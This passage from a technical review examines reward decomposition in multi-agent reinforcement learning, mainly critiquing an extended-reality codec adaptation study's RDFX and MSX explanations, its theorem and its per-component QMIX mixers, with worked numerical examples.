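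The agent itself needs no retraining. The system starts a simulator from the current situation, applies the chosen action, lets the trained policy continue, and records every component at every step. It can therefore split the value by component $k$ and by time $t$ at once:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t,k}\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big]$$

This avoids HRA's error because all the components come from the policy the agent follows. It also shows timing, which ordinary reward bars omit. But the method needs a simulator, and the approach it builds on follows only the most probable future. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident with a 1,000-point penalty, the accident lowers the expected reward by 10 points but doesn't appear in the most probable future. Averaging over many simulated futures would fix this.

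Kim and colleagues tested the system on a standard control problem with four connected water tanks, where an agent sets two pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. With GPT-4.1, the system matched users' questions to the right tool and settings 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the reward decomposition, which can be poor even when the tool and settings are right.

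A language model now chooses the components instead of the designer, and it might group the same reward function differently another time. An engineer can easily check that the new components add up to the original reward on recorded steps. But all three groupings of the decision to attack would pass this check, including the one that hides the agent's losses. A person still has to read the list of components and judge whether it leaves out an important trade-off.

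## What happens when values are split by agent and by reward component together?

Splitting a team's value both ways produces a table with one row per agent and one column per reward component. Each column total has a correct value because the training data record each component's reward separately. Each agent's number within a column is as arbitrary as an ordinary VDN utility. If every component also has its own QMIX mixer, the agents may choose a different joint action from the one that maximizes their own team value.

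### Three agents that set video rates

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) is the main example. It simulates a 5G base station that serves one user of augmented reality (AR), one of virtual reality and one of cloud gaming. Each user has an agent that sets the data rate of their *codec*, the program that compresses the video, every half second. A higher rate allows a better picture, but too much traffic makes packets arrive late or not at all.

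The group's earlier agents learned from a single quality score that mixed delay with packet delivery. The researchers thought that this hid what each part contributed, so they gave each user three separate rewards between 0 and 1:

- *Delay* earns 1 up to 7 milliseconds and falls in steps to 0 above 20. (The formula prints seconds, but the quality table behind it uses milliseconds.)
- *Packet delivery* earns 1 if at least 99% of packets arrive, 0.5 between 95% and 99%, and 0 below that.
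- *Data rate* earns the user's actual rate divided by the highest rate allowed.

For each component $c$, the team receives the reward of the worst-off user:

$$r_c=\min(r_{1,c},\,r_{2,c},\,r_{3,c})$$

A shaping term then adds or subtracts a little as each measure improves or worsens.

Taking the minimum across users stops the team from sacrificing one user for the others, but it also makes the agents depend on each other. Suppose two users each earn 1 if their agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. The team gets 1 only if both agents play A. This is a smaller version of the acting game, and no sum of utilities can reproduce it.

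### One utility per agent and component

In the decomposed version of VDN, each agent $i$ has a utility $Q_{i,c}$ for each reward component $c$, and the team value of a component is the sum of the agents' utilities for it. The decomposed QMIX has a separate mixer for each component. The decomposed QTRAN has a separate set of all QTRAN's networks, including the unrestricted joint network, for each component.

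In the VDN and QMIX versions, an agent adds up its own utilities across components and takes the action with the highest sum:

$$a_i=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{c}Q_{i,c}(h_i,a)$$

Each component has its own training error. The targets for all components assume the same next joint action, as in drQ.

Repeating whole networks takes a lot of computing resources, so Iturria-Rivera and colleagues also built "multi-headed" versions, in which the components share layers and differ only in their outputs. Another version, called "adaptive", adjusts the weight of each component's error during training.

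They compared all nine variants with Adjust Packet Size, an existing rule that changes the codec rate when measurements cross a threshold. Four of the variants improved on it by these average percentages:

| Variant | Quality score | Jitter (variation in delay) | Delay | Packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decomposed VDN** | 6.5 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 45.6 |
| **Decomposed QMIX** | 7.5 | 29.8 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
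| **Decomposed QTRAN** | 7.0 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 60.1 |
| **Adaptive multi-headed QMIX** | 10.7 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 67.9 |

The advantage was clearest for users 400 metres from the station. These are good results for learned control, but they don't show how splitting the reward affected performance. The researchers say their experiments confirm that decomposition doesn't hurt performance, but they didn't include the ordinary VDN, QMIX and QTRAN teams, trained on the undivided reward, that they would have needed to test this.

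### Does packet delivery decide the rate?

To explain the agents' choices, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues averaged each agent's utilities for the rates it selected. They did this for all 27 combinations of three agents, three distances and the three basic methods. Packet delivery had the highest average in every combination except the AR agent at 300 metres under QMIX, where delay was slightly higher. Data rate generally had the lowest average, sometimes below zero.

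They conclude that packet delivery contributes most to the agents' decisions. They also suggest that engineers could use such results to drop reward components and so request fewer measurements from the network.

The averages don't support that conclusion because, as with a single agent's reward bars, a large value need not influence the choice. Suppose the team earns the full packet-delivery reward at every step, whichever rate an agent picks now. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, packet delivery is worth 100 under every action. If the data-rate reward is usually 0.3, its value is about 30, and an action that raises the reward by 0.1 for one step makes the value 30.1. The choice then depends on data rate, although its bar is less than a third as tall.

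The study contains a sign that something like this happened. In the first version of the adaptive training, each component's weight depended only on its average reward during the episode. Packet delivery always received the largest weight, so the team must have earned the most reward from it, which alone would tend to give it the highest value. The researchers found that this large weight left the other components with too little influence and made training unstable, so they changed the formula to give more weight to rewards that vary.

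The low averages for data rate are no better evidence for the researchers' claim that it was the "least desirable reward", because the shaping term can be negative and, in the VDN version, the level of any one agent's data-rate utility is arbitrary.

The explanations also describe situations that the trained agents didn't create. Adjust Packet Size controlled the simulated network, and the trained agents only computed their utilities from what it encountered. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, because they all evaluate the same situations. But if the trained agents would normally avoid congestion, we can learn little about their usual decisions from averages over a congested network.

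A simple way to test a component's influence without retraining is to remove it from the agent's sum for each recorded decision and check whether the agent would still choose the same rate. If removing packet delivery rarely changes the choice, it isn't the main influence, even if its average value is high.

### A comparison that can't come out negative

An RDX compares two particular actions. For an agent with many possible codec rates, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues wanted to compare the chosen rate with all higher rates at once, or with all lower ones. Their measure, the *reward difference fluctuation explanation* (RDFX), is

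$$\Delta_c^{\text{higher}}=\max_a Q_c(a)-\text{average of }Q_c\text{ over the rates above the maximizing one}$$

with a matching formula for lower rates. If no higher rate exists, the formula subtracts the value of the highest rate instead.

The idea is useful, but the first term is a problem. The researchers' description allows the starting point to be either the chosen action or the component's maximum, and their formula uses the maximum. Different components can reach their maximum at different rates, and the agent can choose only one. Suppose an agent has these utilities:

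| Component | Low rate | Medium rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Data rate** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The agent chooses the low rate. Compared with the average of the two higher rates, this choice gains 3 points for delay and loses 2 for data rate. RDFX also gives +3 for delay, but for data rate it starts from the high rate and, with nothing above it, gives 0, so the loss in data rate doesn't appear in the explanation.

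An average can never exceed the maximum, so RDFX can never be negative. The researchers report that it was positive for all chosen actions and take this as a sign that those actions were superior. But if their program follows the formula, even a badly trained agent could not have produced a negative result.

The same problem affects the minimal sufficient explanations (MSX) they computed from RDFX. They found the negative MSX empty everywhere and inferred that the agents believed their choices to be better in every respect. But the negative MSX is always empty when there are no negative differences.

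For some methods the positive MSX was empty too, which the researchers take to mean that all components are equally important. That doesn't follow from the definition by Juozapaitis and colleagues, under which the set is empty whenever the chosen action has no disadvantages. Advantages of 100, 1 and 1 give an empty MSX, as do advantages of 2, 2 and 2.

At some distances, packet delivery was the only component in the positive MSX. This may not mean that it outweighed disadvantages of the agent's choice, because there may have been none. In that case, the MSX is the smallest set of components with a total above zero. Any single positive component is enough, and the tie-breaking rule selects the largest, so packet delivery would be in the MSX because it varied most with the codec rate.

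The most plausible result is that delay mattered more in comparisons with higher rates and data rate mattered more in comparisons with lower ones. We would expect this if an agent chooses a middle rate because a higher one would delay packets and a lower one would deliver less video. Recomputing RDFX from the rate the agent chose would show whether the pattern holds and reveal any disadvantages.

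### What the theorem covers

Iturria-Rivera and colleagues offer a theorem to justify splitting the value both ways. It states that the team's action value is a weighted sum over agents and components:

$$Q^\pi(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\sigma_{i,c}\,Q^\pi_{i,c}$$

where the $\sigma_{i,c}$ are fixed weights in the reward. The proof assumes that the team reward is a sum of individual rewards, each of which depends only on that agent's state and action. It also assumes that the probability of the next state splits into a sum of one term per agent.

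The codec study doesn't meet the first assumption, because its team reward is the minimum of the users' rewards, not their sum. If the users' delay rewards are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, their sum is 2.25, but the team receives 0.5. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which splits a single agent's value by component and by time, states the relevant condition that the total reward must be a linear function of its parts. In the codec study, the total is linear in the three team components but not in the nine rewards of individual users.

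The proof also uses one symbol for two quantities. It first defines an agent's value as the agent's immediate reward plus a term that involves the whole team's future value, and later as the discounted sum of the agent's own rewards. These quantities differ whenever an agent's current action affects a teammate's later rewards.

Even if these problems were fixed, the theorem would not cover the QMIX version, because it derives a weighted sum. That form fits VDN, but QMIX's mixers can be nonlinear and can change with the state. The theorem also doesn't address whether agents that choose by adding up their own utilities will find the joint action with the highest team value.

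### When the agents disagree with their own team value

They may not find it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are two components. The first mixer multiplies the sum of the agents' utilities by 10, and the second multiplies it by 1. Agent 2's utilities are all 0, and agent 1 has these:

| Agent 1's action | Utility for component 1 | Utility for component 2 | Sum that agent 1 uses | Team value |
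|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 picks B, although the team value is 8 points higher for A. Both mixers satisfy QMIX's rule, and each component satisfies IGM by itself, since A is best for component 1 and B for component 2. The conflict arises because the agent adds utilities that the mixers scale differently.

Training doesn't remove the conflict, because no component's error depends on how large its utilities are relative to another component's. Multiplying agent 1's utilities for component 1 by ten and reducing the first mixer's factor from 10 to 1 leaves every team value unchanged, but agent 1's sums become 10 for A and 2 for B, so it now picks A. With separate mixers, the arbitrary scale of the utilities can therefore change what the agents do, whereas in ordinary QMIX it changes only how the utilities look.

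Plain sums avoid this problem because the order of addition doesn't matter:

$$\sum_c\sum_i Q_{i,c}=\sum_i\sum_c Q_{i,c}$$

If each agent maximizes its own total across reward components, the team maximizes the sum of those totals. The same holds for weighted sums if each agent's weight is positive and the same in every component. It can fail with a nonlinear mixer, even if every component uses the same one. Suppose the mixer squares non-negative utilities and adds them, and an agent's utilities in two components are (3, 0) for action A and (2, 2) for action B. The agent picks B because its total is 4 rather than 3, but the team value is higher for A, at 9 rather than 8.

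Table B shows what separate mixers can gain and lose. Suppose its payoffs come from two components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play A** | 20 | -12 | 8 |
| **Exactly one plays A** | 0 | -12 | -12 |
| **Neither plays A** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two monotonic mixers, one for each component, can represent the components, although no single monotonic mixer can represent the total. For component 1, each agent's utility is 1 for A and 0 otherwise. For component 2, it is 0 for A and 1 otherwise. Each mixer then only has to give a higher value when both utilities are 1. The resulting team value is exact and is highest for AA.

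However, each agent's utilities add up to 1 for every action, so their totals don't show which action is better. Doubling the utilities for component 1 makes both agents play A and earn 8, while doubling those for component 2 makes them play B or C and earn 0. The mixers can compensate for either change, so the team value is exactly right in both cases.

QTRAN avoids the problem if all its components use the same preferred joint action. If QTRAN's conditions on the utilities are summed over the components, the result is the same conditions for the total. The preferred joint action therefore also has the highest total value, at least to the extent that training meets the conditions.

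This does not show that the codec agents often disagreed with their team value. All their rewards had similar ranges, which may have kept the utilities on similar scales, and a QMIX variant had the best overall results. With three agents, an engineer could evaluate every combination of rates in recorded situations and count how often the agents miss the best one. A safer design would use a single mixer to choose actions and separate team-level networks to learn the component values of the resulting policy. It would keep the explanation by kind of reward but lose the split by agent.

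### Which parts of the table training determines

Table A shows what remains arbitrary even when the mixers are plain sums. Suppose its payoffs combine points for deliveries with a cost for energy. Deliveries earn 12 at AA, 7 at AB, 8 at BA and 3 at BB, while energy costs 2, 1, 1 and 0. The totals are then 10, 6, 7 and 3, as before. Both of these splits of the value at AA fit all the payoffs:

| | Deliveries | Energy | Agent's total |
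|---|---|---|---|
| **First split, agent 1** | 5.75 | -1 | 4.75 |
| **First split, agent 2** | 6.25 | -1 | 5.25 |
| **Second split, agent 1** | 0.75 | 4 | 4.75 |
| **Second split, agent 2** | 11.25 | -6 | 5.25 |
| **Team, in both splits** | 12 | -2 | 10 |

In the second split, agent 1 appears to save energy while agent 2 makes the deliveries. The first split shows no such division of labour, and nothing in the game supports one. Each agent's total is the same in both splits, so knowing the correct totals would not be enough to work out the cells.

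With $n$ agents and $C$ components, $n-1$ free constants can be moved between agents in each column, for a total of $(n-1)C$. The codec study has three agents and three components, so it has six free constants for nine cells.

The gaps between an agent's actions can't vary in this way. In both splits, switching agent 1 from B to A adds 4 points for deliveries and subtracts 1 for energy. An observer can therefore say that agent 1 prefers A because of deliveries and despite the energy. This amounts to an RDX for one agent, and it is the most useful information in this kind of table.

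If each reward component has its own QMIX mixer, the observer needs the swap effect from each mixer instead. These effects may not explain the agent's choice, because the agent chose by summing its unmixed utilities.

| What an observer might read | With plain sums | With separate QMIX mixers |
|---|---|---|
| **Team value of one component** | Has a correct value, which a sum may be unable to represent | Has a correct value, which a monotonic mixer may be unable to represent |
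| **One agent's utility for one component** | Arbitrary up to a constant | Arbitrary in level and scale |
| **Gap between an agent's two actions in one component** | Average effect on that component, given the teammates' actions in the data | Shows which action is better, not by how much |
| **An agent's total over all components** | A VDN utility, arbitrary up to a constant | Predicts the action, but depends on arbitrary scales |

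The gaps have even this meaning only if the data include enough different joint actions. Splitting the reward also doesn't help VDN with games like Table B. For a one-step game and a fixed dataset, the formula that Wang, Ren and colleagues derived is linear in the payoffs, so adding an agent's component utilities gives its ordinary VDN utility, up to a constant, with the same fitting errors.

The codec simulator could support a different table in which every cell has a correct value. It measures all nine user-level rewards before it takes the minimum, so a separate network could learn to predict each one. An operator could use these predictions to see which user is likely to suffer delays. But the predictions would not add up to the team value, and they would describe how each user fares rather than what that user's agent contributed.

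### Other teams with decomposed rewards

Most work that uses reward decomposition to explain behavior still concerns single agents. The 2025 edition of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts ten works that explain actions through expected rewards, mainly by reward decomposition. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the codec experiment in another domain or tested, with people, a table that splits values by agent and reward component.

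*Prioritized Value-Decomposition Network for Explainable AI-Enabled Network Slicing* (Salehi, Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor. All six of the codec study's authors worked on it, so it isn't independent evidence. Network slicing divides a wireless network's capacity among services with different needs. One agent allocates capacity to users who need high throughput, and the other to users who need short delays. Each agent has its own objective, so splitting values by agent seems to be the same as splitting them by kind of reward.

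The split by agent matches the split by reward component only if each agent learns its value from its own objective. Salehi and colleagues write that each agent receives only the joint reward, so a constant can be added to one agent's utility and subtracted from the other's without changing the total. Their reward formula also adjusts each agent's term for changes in the other's performance, so the objectives aren't fully separate. They present the split as an explanation of how allocation decisions affect the network, but their experiments measure only performance. Their method raised throughput by 16% and cut delay by 22% compared with ordinary VDN.

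*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method first published in 2023, keeps the team reward as a list of objectives for a different purpose, which is to let one trained system produce many policies, such as a faster one and a more economical one. A user states how much each objective matters, and the agents receive these preferences as an input. Each agent estimates a value for every objective, and parallel mixing networks combine the agents' estimates.

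MO-MIX therefore has the same table as the codec study, although Hu and colleagues use it for control, not explanation. If agents in such a system apply the user's preferences to their own unmixed utilities, differences in scale are again a problem. A user who gives speed and economy equal weight may get a policy that strongly favours whichever happens to have larger utilities.

In several recent methods, "reward decomposition" means a split by agent alone. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a language model compares pairs of situations from each agent's perspective, and its rankings train a reward function for that agent. Xie, Zhou and colleagues divide the team reward into individual rewards so that agents can make better use of stored experience.

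*COSAC* (2026) also splits by agent, but its calculation is simple enough to apply to each component in turn. It models the expected team reward as a sum of one number per agent and action. It fits these numbers to a batch of recorded joint actions by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large numbers that makes the answer unique. With a very small penalty and uniform data, the method would give 4.75 and 5.25 for AA in Table A, and applying it separately to deliveries and energy would give the first split above. The second split fits the payoffs just as well, and only the penalty on large numbers rules it out.
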